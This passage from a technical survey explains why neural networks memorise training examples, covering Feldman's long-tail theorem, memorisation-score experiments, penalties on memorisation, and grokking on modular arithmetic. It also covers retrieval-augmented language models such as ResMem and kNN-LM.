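A kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the formula for $\tau_1$ gives the average frequency of a kind given that it appeared once. If the classifier gets that single example wrong, it gets the whole kind wrong, which adds $\tau_1$ to its error on average. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice or more.

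Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two equally likely labels. Half of all data come from 500 unusual kinds, each with a frequency of one in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 outlier kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. About 184 unusual kinds and 500 outlier kinds will then appear exactly once in the training set, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.00027. A learner that guesses the labels of these 684 examples gets about 342 wrong, so its test error is about $342\times0.00027$, or 9 percentage points, above the minimum.

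| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every label | 0% | 34% | 34 |
| Guesses for every kind that appears once | 34% | 43% | 9 |
| Guesses only for outliers that appear once | 25% | 34% | 9 |

The second learner has a much smaller gap than the first but a higher test error, so choosing the one with the smaller gap would be a mistake. The third learner, which would match the first's accuracy while memorising far fewer labels, is impossible in this model. A single example is not enough to determine whether its kind is unusual or an outlier, so a learner must memorise the 500 useless labels to benefit from the 184 useful ones.

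Feldman also computes a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$). About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its test error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does no better than chance on these examples has a test error about 7 percentage points above the minimum of about 15%.

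How much error this adds depends on how much of the data comes from kinds with a frequency near $1/n$. Feldman proves that ignoring the single examples adds almost no error if every kind is either much more common or much rarer than that. The theorem therefore explains the behaviour of real networks only if real datasets contain many kinds with a frequency near $1/n$.

Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorising but need not remove it. If the observed label of the only example of its kind has a 90% chance of being right, and the only alternative has a 10% chance, the benefit of fitting it is 80% of what it would be without noise. The learner should still fit it, even though one such label in ten is wrong. The learner need not fit a wrong label on a common kind of example, because it can infer the right label from the others of that kind.

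The theorem concerns only labels. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes problems in which any sufficiently accurate model must store almost everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the prediction.

### Memorising with neighbours or with a margin

Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so fitting one helps only if it also changes the model's answers for others of the same kind. Feldman calls this effect coupling and multiplies the error added by each unfitted example by the coupling's strength. The one-nearest-neighbour rule has full coupling if every kind forms a tight cluster far from the others. But a model can fit its data without coupling. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) proves that some common ways of constructing networks to fit any dataset produce networks that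 do not generalise, however many examples they receive.

Feldman proves that linear classifiers can also have nearly full coupling if they reach at least half of the largest possible margin and different kinds of example point in nearly perpendicular directions. Round clusters with random centres satisfy the second condition if the number of dimensions is somewhat above $n^2$. The long-tail theorem then applies to these classifiers as well as to a neighbour rule, so a learner can memorise the labels it needs by finding a boundary with a wide margin. The theorem therefore supports the claim that accurate models must memorise labels, but not the further claim that they do so by comparing new inputs with stored ones.

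If memorising is necessary, limiting it should reduce accuracy. Differentially private training limits how far any one example can change a model's predictions, which caps every memorisation score. Feldman cites private networks with accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The same networks reached 99.2% and 92.8% without private training. These results suggest that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy, but private training also adds noise, which could reduce accuracy for other reasons.

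In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, dropout made random labels harder to fit with little loss of accuracy on real data, which seems to count against Feldman's account. Feldman replies that nearly all their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%. By the averaging argument, those networks had average memorisation scores of at least about 0.2, so the regularisers had not stopped them from memorising real labels.

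The theory also predicts that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for groups with fewer training examples. Suppose there are ten classes and 5,000 kinds of example whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and no memorisation score may exceed 0.5. The limit lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If one dataset combines a group of each size, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy.

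### Retraining on thousands of subsets

Measuring the scores directly would require retraining many times without each example, which means millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to a few thousand by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Of their 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, about 2,800 were trained on any given image and 1,200 were not. The difference in accuracy between the two groups on that image estimates its score, and the same networks can be used for every image. Feldman and Zhang trained another 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

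Leaving out 30% of the data changes what the score measures, because the training set then has fewer similar images to make up for a missing one. Networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 had a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with about 76% for networks trained on the full set. If both groups fit nearly all their training labels, the average score is about 0.28 with 70% of the data and 0.24 with all of it.

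About 32% of ImageNet's training images had scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring images include mislabelled and ambiguous ones as well as unusual ones. Removing the mislabelled images should not lower accuracy, so the others probably matter more than the average suggests.

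Feldman and Zhang then looked for individual training images that help a model label individual test images. They defined the influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ with the same formula as the memorisation score, except that the model has to label $x'_j$ instead of $x_i$. They kept same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

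| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in a pair | Share of test set | Test images with only one such partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

To check the pairs, they retrained on CIFAR-100 after removing the paired training images. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72% to 45% on the 888 paired test images. Those images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The memory account predicts this result, since it holds that removing similar stored examples removes the correct answers that depend on them and hardly changes other answers.

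Some of the effect comes from how people collected the photographs. Influences above 0.4 nearly always involved near-duplicates or pictures from the same shoot, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same shoot.

For the other 91% of CIFAR-100's test images, no single memorised image had enough influence to meet the threshold. The memory account could still be right about them, because a neighbour vote among dozens of similar images would also give the same answer if one were removed. Measuring influence one image at a time can detect dependence on a rare example, but it is little help in studying common ones.

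Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the subsets. Only 38 images then had scores of 0.25 or more, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed odd images close to typical ones of the same class, so the last layer could label them correctly without being trained on them. Measurements of the last layer alone can therefore miss memorisation, because an image may lie well inside its class there, with a wide margin and neighbours that all share its label, as a result of earlier layers memorising where to put it.

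Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to the mixture of unusual and mislabelled images among the high scorers. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, they argue that the theory lumps together rare classes, unusual members of common classes, and plain errors. This is unavoidable in Feldman's model, because a learner cannot tell useful single examples from useless ones. A real learner may have clues, and Li and colleagues discuss several, such as how much separately trained models disagree about an example. If such clues are reliable, a learner could memorise less without losing accuracy.

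### Penalising memorisation during training

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress memorisation directly. They gave each training image a fixed random label alongside its real one, and added an extra output layer, or head, to predict the random label from the network's last hidden layer. The network itself trained only on the real labels. If the head can still learn the random ones, the hidden layer must contain enough detail to tell individual images apart.

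The head reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet with 100,000 different random labels when attached to a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. It failed when attached to a network with untrained weights, so it could not do this by itself.

To suppress memorisation, Becker and colleagues add a penalty of $|\log(1-\hat p)|$ for each image, where $\hat p$ is the probability the head assigns to the image's correct random label. The penalty rises steeply as $\hat p$ approaches 1. It changes only the layers below the head, so the head is still trained to identify images while those layers learn to make them harder to identify.

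On ImageNet, the penalty raised the transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5% and lowered its training accuracy. Ten heads with different random labels raised test accuracy to 69.2%. The gain disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data so that the head could not learn them. On CIFAR-100, a convolutional network and a vision transformer both kept their training accuracy under the penalty but lost test accuracy, so the difference from ImageNet seems to come from the data and not the type of network.

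Becker and colleagues attribute this to undersampling. If a class has many training images, the features they share are probably typical of the class, and a network that can use only shared features will learn the right ones. If a class has few images, the features they share may be an accident of the sample. New images may then resemble one training image more than the class as a whole, and a network that has lost the details of that image misclassifies them.

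The best evidence for this comes from experiments that keep the network the same and change only the training set:

- On small random subsets of ImageNet, the head learned more of the random labels, so there was more memorisation to suppress. The penalty nevertheless improved test accuracy only when the network had a large part of the dataset.
- With wrong labels added to ImageNet, the penalty helped considerably. When 10% of the labels were wrong, it reduced the fitting of those labels while accuracy on the correctly labelled training images stayed high.
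- On ImageNet-LT, a version in which some classes have very few training images, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Larger classes sometimes gained and sometimes lost.

The last result fits Feldman's prediction that small groups lose most, though the penalty in that experiment was ten times as strong as the best setting for the full ImageNet. The penalty did less damage on a version of CIFAR-100 whose test set had no near-duplicates of training images, so part of the original loss came from duplicates rather than undersampling.

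It is less clear what the penalty suppresses. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, heads on layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting the random labels. Penalising all 12 layers removed the memorisation that the heads could detect, but test accuracy did not improve. The gain on ImageNet may therefore depend on where the network stores details of individual images, as well as on how much it stores.

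The head's success differs from label memorisation. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on individual images had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. A network can store two near-identical images in detail, yet both can have low scores because training on either one is enough for it to label the other. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy but left training accuracy unchanged, so the gap between them widened. The average memorisation score equals this gap, so label memorisation must have risen while the head's accuracy fell. The CIFAR-100 result is therefore evidence that networks benefit from keeping details of individual images, but not that they benefit from memorising more labels.

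With the penalty, the ImageNet transformer's accuracy on adversarial examples from a standard attack rose from 16.6% to 18.0%. Its ordinary accuracy rose by about as much, so there is little sign that the penalty increased the margin, the distance between the images and the boundary.

### Combining rare features

In Feldman's model, a memorised example helps only with new inputs of its own kind. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can sometimes help with inputs unlike any in the training set. The setting is linear regression in which each input has a few active features, some common and some very rare, and the learner uses the solution with the smallest weights.

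Suppose many examples have already fixed the weights of two common features at 3 and 1. One training example combines the first common feature with a rare one and has the label 8, so the rare feature must have weight 5. Another combines the second common feature with a different rare one and has the label 3, so that rare feature must have weight 2. The model then predicts 7 for an input with only the two rare features. The two closest stored examples have labels 8 and 3, so copying either label would give the wrong answer.

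Zhou and colleagues prove that this works for most rare features in the training data when feature frequencies fall steeply enough. Most examples then contain at most one rare feature, and the rest of the example is already known. If labels are noisy, a weight learned from a single example includes that example's noise, so the error grows with the number of features in the new input whose weights were learned this way.

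They tested the idea on networks that take three images as input and predict the sum of their labels. Most of the images were MNIST digits. Ten were characters from other alphabets, each with its own label from 0 to 9, and each appeared exactly once in training. Every test input contained two of those ten images, a combination that never occurred in training. Strong weight decay prevented memorisation in half the runs.

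| How the network combines the images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one output per image | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on features of each image | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on those features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

In the first three networks, weight decay raised the training loss only slightly but made the test loss about five to sixteen times as large. The fourth also fitted its training data, with a loss of 0.002, but failed on the new combinations. Memorising helped only in networks built to process each image separately, and in the first of these the addition is part of the design. The test also reused the exact character images from training, so it measures whether a network can recombine what it has stored, not whether it recognises a new drawing of the same character.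 Zhou and colleagues add that memorising can do harm when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur with an unrelated one.

### A network with a separate memory

If networks benefit from storing rare examples, one that is too small to store them should improve when it has a memory attached. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, built such a system:

1. Train a network as usual.
2. For each training example, compute the residual $r_i$, which is the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest) minus the network's probabilities.
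3. For a new input, find the training examples closest to it in one of the network's hidden layers, and average their residuals with more weight on the closer ones.
4. Add this average to the network's own probabilities and choose the class with the highest total.

For example, suppose the network gives a photograph of a rose 0.55 for "poppy" and 0.35 for "rose". If it made the same mistake on similar training images, their average residual might be $-0.2$ for "poppy" and $+0.2$ for "rose". Adding these residuals to the network's prediction would change the answer to "rose".

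On CIFAR-100, the memory raised the accuracy of a small eight-layer network from 56.46% to 59.66%. It corrected the network's predictions for 5.89% of the test images and turned correct predictions into wrong ones for 2.70%. The improvement was larger with more training data, which was harder for the small network to fit by itself. For predicting the next word in web text, Yang and colleagues used a memory of about 1.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which raised the accuracy of a small language model from 38.01% to 40.87%, and that of a much larger one from 44.8% to 45.6%.

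They also prove why the memory should store residuals instead of the labels themselves. Their example is a linear model whose weights have length at most $L<1$, trained on a target that needs weights of length 1. Apart from constants, the squared error with a one-neighbour memory is at most

$$d^2L^2\,n^{-2/3}+d^2(1-L)^2\left(\frac{\log n^{1/d}}{n}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The first term is for the part that the linear model can learn, and the second for the part left to the memory. In 20 dimensions, halving the first term takes about three times as much data, but halving the second takes about a million times as much. A memory with no model beside it ($L=0$) has only the slow term, so it pays to let the model learn as much as it can first.

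ResMem shows that comparing inputs with stored examples can improve a network, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks work this way. On CIFAR-100, ResMem averages its correction over 53 neighbours, so much of the gain may come from many similar images rather than single rare ones. A network that fits its training set perfectly has residuals of zero, so the memory adds nothing to it. The larger language model may have gained less because large models already store more examples in their weights or, just as plausibly, because it had learned better general rules and made fewer mistakes for the memory to correct.

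## Grokking: memorising first and generalising later, from 2022

Memorising a rare photograph can help a network with new photographs that resemble it, but memorising one entry in an arithmetic table doesn't help with a missing entry unless the network also finds the rule behind the table. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI and Google reported that a small network can memorise part of a table, fail on the rest, and learn the rule much later, with no change to its training set. They called this grokking. It allows an unusually clean comparison between memorising and generalising, because both models are the same network at different times, with the same training accuracy.

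### Filling in an arithmetic table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on equations in modular arithmetic, where every result is a remainder (60 + 50 modulo 97 is 13). Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 12 comes before 13. In the main experiment, they trained a network on a random half of the equations for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become close to perfect.

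A neighbour rule on the raw symbols cannot do this. For addition, the stored entries closest to 20 + 30 are those that share one number in the same position, such as 20 + 31. All of them have the wrong answer, because changing one number always changes the sum. The same problem arises with the strings of bits labelled by parity. The memory account can explain the late success only if the network first learns a better measure of similarity.

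Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest one that worked. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together. On a table of permutations, when the training set was 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, however, the networks memorised up to 95% of the table but did not learn the rest within the allowed time.

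### From a fixed kernel to a wider margin

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to a change in the margin that training maximises. They study smooth homogeneous networks of order $L$, trained with a small weight decay $\lambda$. The weights start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\alpha$ is large and $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector that gives every input a score of zero.

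For a long time the weights shrink but hardly turn, so that $\theta(t)\approx\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta$. If $\delta(t)$ is the small change relative to $\bar\theta$ after rescaling, the score of an input is about

$$f(x;\theta)\approx\big(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\big)^L\;\nabla f(\bar\theta;x)\cdot\delta(t).$$

With $L=2$ and $\alpha=100$, the factor in front starts at 10,000, so a tiny $\delta$ is enough to fit the training set. The network then behaves like a linear classifier on the features $\nabla f(\bar\theta;x)$. This is a kernel machine whose similarity measure comes from the starting weights and does not adapt to the data.

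The factor falls to 1 at about

$$t=\frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

After that, small changes to the weights can no longer fit the data, so the weights must change direction. They approach a stationary point of the normalised margin, the kind of solution that Lyu and Li had found for training without weight decay. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the time before this transition, as does raising $\alpha$ from 100 to 10,000. The transition is sharp. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the fixed-kernel description still holds at 99% of this time, and by 101% the weights are close to the direction of a stationary point. In experiments on addition modulo 97 with a two-layer ReLU network, larger starting weights and smaller weight decay both delayed the rise in test accuracy, as the formula predicts.

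In one of their examples, the network acts as a look-up table early in training. It has to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of the entries. The theory predicts that it will at first return the known value wherever it has seen an entry or its mirror image, and zero everywhere else. In the experiment, the network fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million, when the network learned that all the rows are multiples of one another.

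The early phase also maximises a margin, measured relative to the fixed features. In a simple linear network, the early solution has the largest margin for a given Euclidean length of the weights. If training reaches the global optimum, the later solution has the largest margin for a given sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours using few coordinates. The later margin is better only when its norm suits the data. With 256 examples whose labels depended on three of 100,000 coordinates, test accuracy reached 100% only after the switch to the later solution. Lyu and colleagues then built data with a wide Euclidean gap between the classes, and test accuracy was 100% early on but fell to nearly 50% later, which they call "misgrokking".

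Accuracy can rise suddenly even when the scores change smoothly. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) gives a solvable example of this, in which all the test margins cross zero within one limited interval. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so the whole rise happens in that interval.

### Periodic features from the largest margin

Networks that have grokked modular addition contain weights that rise and fall like waves as the input number increases. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive these waves from the margin alone. Their network has one hidden layer and squares the input to each unit. Its score for answer $c$ is

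$$f(a,b)_c=\sum_i\big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2\,w_i(c).$$

They measure the weights by taking the length of each unit's weight vector, cubing it, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. If $p$ is an odd prime and there are at least $4(p-1)$ units, the largest normalised margin on the complete table is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

In any network that reaches the maximum margin, each active unit's weight vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$ are cosine waves of a single frequency, and the units together use all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies.

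The proof finds an upper limit on the margin and then a network that reaches it:

1. Replace the smallest margin in the table by the average margin, and the best wrong score by the average wrong score. Neither change can lower the result, so its maximum is an upper limit on $\gamma^*$.
2. The average is a sum of separate contributions from the units. Let $\hat u(j)$ be the strength of frequency $j$ in $u$. A unit contributes
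$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$
3. Maximise this for a fixed length of the unit's weights. Each term is a product of three strengths, while the length depends on their squares, so concentrating on one frequency pays. Dividing the same squared length equally between two frequencies cuts the contribution to 71%.
4. Combine units of every frequency so that all entries of the table have the same margin and all wrong answers tie. The average then equals the minimum, and the network reaches the upper limit.

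Using all the frequencies together gives a much larger margin than using one. Units of frequency $\zeta$ can combine to give answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. For $p=97$ and one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong one 0.998, a margin of 0.002. Dividing the same total norm equally among all 48 frequencies raises the margin to about 1.01. The correct answer still scores 1, but every wrong answer scores about −0.01 because the cosines nearly cancel.

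In experiments, networks of this type approached the predicted margin and had single-frequency units. Ordinary ReLU networks with a penalty on the squared weights came close, with about 90% of a typical unit's power at one frequency. But the theorem assumes that the training set is the complete table, so it explains which features appear but not how a network gets missing entries right. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) helps fill this gap by giving a generalisation guarantee, dependent on the normalised margin, for networks trained on part of the modular addition table. It also shows that a network still in its fixed-kernel phase cannot generalise unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all the pairs, however large the table.

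*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives the same single-frequency features from the gradients of a two-layer network trained on squared error, without using margins, so the waves do not prove that margins are responsible. In this account, memorising is a necessary first step, because the error signal to the hidden units carries useful information about the labels only after the output layer has fitted them using random hidden features. Each hidden unit then moves towards a feature that correlates strongly with the labels.

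### Less weight for the same output

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe the change as a competition between circuits, which are parts of the network that compute scores from inputs. They propose that grokking needs both a memorising circuit and a general one, and that the general circuit takes longer to learn but produces the same scores with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually transfers weight to the general circuit. Scores relative to the size of the weights are close to a normalised margin, so this explanation overlaps a good deal with that of Lyu and colleagues.

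*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) constructs two networks that fit the same training data with weights of very different sizes. The inputs are strings of $d$ values of $\pm1$, and the label is the product of the first two values. The memorising network has one ReLU unit for each training example, active only on that example, and outputs zero for any other input. The general network has four units, one for each combination of the first two values. Both networks give every training example a score of exactly $\pm1$. With 100 examples, 20 values per string and units of scale 1, the squared length of the weights is 38,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the general one, so the general network has a far larger normalised margin.

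The memorising network needs another unit for each new example, while the general network stays the same size. Varma and colleagues expected the same pattern in trained transformers, so they predicted a critical training set size below which memorising requires smaller weights than learning the rule. They tested this on addition modulo 113, using networks trained on random labels as pure memorisers. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while networks that had learned the rule did not. However, the weights varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than networks that had learned the rule.

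Their more surprising prediction was "ungrokking". They trained a network on the complete table until it made no errors, then continued training on only a small part of it. The rule still fitted every remaining example, yet accuracy on the removed examples fell to nearly zero when the remaining part was small enough. As they predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 new runs ended with middling test accuracy, which suggests a mixture of both circuits.

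Ungrokking is good evidence that training selects the solution with the larger output relative to the size of its weights, and equally good evidence that this solution can be the wrong one. Training normally favours the rule for this reason, but when the training set is smaller than the critical size, it favours the look-up table instead.

### Falling and growing norms

Under the efficiency account, the weights should shrink as the network moves to the more efficient solution, and often they do. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran 384 configurations of a fully connected network on modular addition and division, and tracked the weight norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a substantial delay between memorising and generalising, the norm was lower at generalisation, with a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation.

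But the original experiment on division used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete for this reason, and suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent does a similar job more slowly. Other experiments show that the norm need not fall at all:

- *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the norm grew throughout.
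- In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a penalty on the sum of absolute weights led to grokking while their Euclidean length increased.
- *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that networks generalised quickly and consistently when the experimenters kept resetting the weights to their original norm. It attributes the effect of weight decay to larger steps relative to the weights.

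These results are a problem for the idea that a smaller norm causes generalisation. They are a much smaller problem for the margin account, because a normalised margin can grow while the norm grows, as in Lyu and Li's theorem.

### Memorising time against generalising time

Margins and efficiency concern which solution the network ends up with, but whether generalisation is delayed also depends on which solution it learns first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured memorising and generalising speeds separately for small transformers learning division modulo a prime $p$ from half the table. The memorising time $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the number of passes through the data needed to reach 99% training accuracy on an equally large set of examples with random labels. The generalising time $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of passes needed to reach 99% accuracy on the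 missing half of the real table.

The smallest networks neither memorised nor generalised. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the training set. Still larger ones memorised first and generalised later. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which all ten runs showed a delay had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the predicted size, at which memorising and generalising took equal time. The delay usually began in networks with about 32% fewer weights than predicted.

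The times approximately followed

$$T_{\text{gen}}=A\,p^{-0.452}P^{-1.11},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}=2.94\,e^{15.5f},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $A$ is about $8\times10^8$, and $f$ is the share of the network's storage capacity that random labels for the training set would fill. Putting numbers into these formulas gives roughly the following times, in passes through the data.

| Weights | Prime 113: memorise / generalise | Prime 199: memorise / generalise |
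|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 210 / 120 | over a million / 96 |
| 1 million | 7 / 21 | 58 / 16 |
| 10 million | 3 / 1.6 | 4 / 1.2 |

For the prime 113, only the middle network should memorise first. A larger prime means a larger table, which networks take longer to memorise but, according to the fitted formula, slightly less time to generalise from. The range of network sizes that memorise before they generalise therefore narrows as the prime grows, and the formulas predict that it disappears at a prime of about 168. Beyond that, no network of any size should grok in all ten runs.

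The 95% interval for this limit is wide, from 149 to 193. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking beyond 168, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The general trend therefore holds, but not the exact limit. A network may also be memorising while it learns the rule, so the generalising time does not measure generalisation alone.

Networks that generalise with no delay are hard to reconcile with Tian's claim that memorising has to come first, at least if memorising means fitting the whole training set. The effect of network size also seems to depend on the design. In Song and Ye's transformers, doubling the number of weights roughly halved the time taken to generalise. In Kataria's fully connected networks, doubling the width reduced that time only by a factor of about 1.2, while doubling the share of the table used for training reduced it by a factor of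 4.

### Flat solutions and trapped networks

Another possible cause is flatness, or low sharpness. Harwani tested it with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. On modular addition, the method produced by far the flattest solutions, but none of 180 runs without weight decay grokked. Of 200 runs with weight decay, some of which also used the method, 99% grokked. Adding the method to weight decay made grokking up to four times as fast, measured in passes through the data. Each step takes about twice the computation, so the speedup in total computation is smaller.

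His construction with the two networks suggests why. The memorising and the general network are equally flat by one standard measure, so a preference for flatness does not favour either one. But in a certain range of small weights, ordinary gradient descent would stay at the memorising solution, while sharpness-aware minimisation would leave it. Weight decay has to bring the network into this range first.

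Delayed generalisation can occur even without a memorising solution. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with no activation functions on noisy data that such networks could not fit exactly. The data had two features to learn, and the network started in a state where it had learned only the stronger one. Weight decay creates a barrier around this state, so the loss has to rise before it can fall further. Random variation between small batches of examples carried the network over the barrier after about 5,500 passes through the data. With only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 passes and then dropped sharply towards it.

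However, Ersoy and Wiesner put the network in the trapped state on purpose. When it started from ordinary random weights, it reached the good solution in about 10 passes. They showed that a barrier can cause such a delay, but not that one causes it in Power and colleagues' transformers, which did fit their training data perfectly. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a kernel method, so similar curves may well have different causes.

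### Beyond small tables

An arithmetic table has a finite number of entries, no wrong labels and one short rule that covers everything. Varma and colleagues think the sharp change depends on having no solutions between the memorising and the general ones. By contrast, they expect language modelling to need many circuits, for spelling, grammar and so on, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Improvements would then be spread over training, making a single jump in overall accuracy unlikely.

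In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on more natural data (images, text and molecules) by using unusually large starting weights. They also removed the delay before generalisation on arithmetic tasks. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites Golechha's report of grokking on MNIST digits and IMDb film reviews without weight decay.

The generalisation in such experiments can be modest. When Harwani repeated the Omnigrok experiments, he counted a network as having generalised at 60% test accuracy on the digits and 54% on the reviews, where guessing between the two classes would score 50%. Both figures are far below the perfect accuracy reached on arithmetic tables. On ordinary photographs, Arpit and colleagues' networks had learned in the reverse order, fitting the random labels last.

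## Facts and rules in generative models, from 2020

A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, often has to recall exactly what it saw in training, whereas a classifier can forget a training example without harm if it labels new inputs correctly. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives English verbs as an example. A model that has learned the rule for regular verbs can turn "jump" into "jumped", but no rule turns "go" into "went" or names the capital of France. In Feldman's long-tail theorem, memorising lowers the error on similar new inputs. For a language model, recall is part of the task itself, and test error on new inputs does not measure it. A wide margin or a similar example cannot supply an arbitrary fact that was missing from the training set.

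### Looking up the next word

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, a paper presented at a conference in 2020, attached a memory to a language model that they had already trained:

1. Run the model over a collection of text. At each position, store the vector by which the model represents the preceding words, together with the word that came next.
2. For a new context, compute its vector and find the 1,024 stored vectors closest to it.
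3. Give each neighbour a weight of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its squared distance, and add up the weights of neighbours with the same next word. Rescaling the totals to sum to 1 gives a distribution $p_{\text{kNN}}$.
4. Mix this with the model's own distribution, giving the neighbours a share $s$:

$$p(w)=s\,p_{\text{kNN}}(w)+(1-s)\,p_{\text{LM}}(w).$$

On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words, the mixture worked best with a weight of 0.25 on the neighbours. One test passage described a New Zealand rugby tour and broke off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The language model gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 12.4%. A training article about the team's captain contained almost the same phrase, so the neighbours gave "development" a probability of 99.8%. The mixture gives it about 34%.

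The usual measure of such models is perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The memory reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although it held only text the model had already trained on. It could also replace training on more text. A model trained on 100 million words had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on three billion had 15.17. Giving the first model a memory of the three billion words reduced its perplexity to 13.73.

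Khandelwal and colleagues explain this by saying that learning which contexts are alike is easier than predicting what follows them. A reader can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have the same continuations without knowing any of his books. To test whether a model could do as well by memorising the training set in its weights, they trained a second model without dropout until its training loss reached zero. Mixing that model with the original improved validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the explicit memory. The memory account therefore describes this system well, but the similarity measure came from a network that had not memorised its training set.

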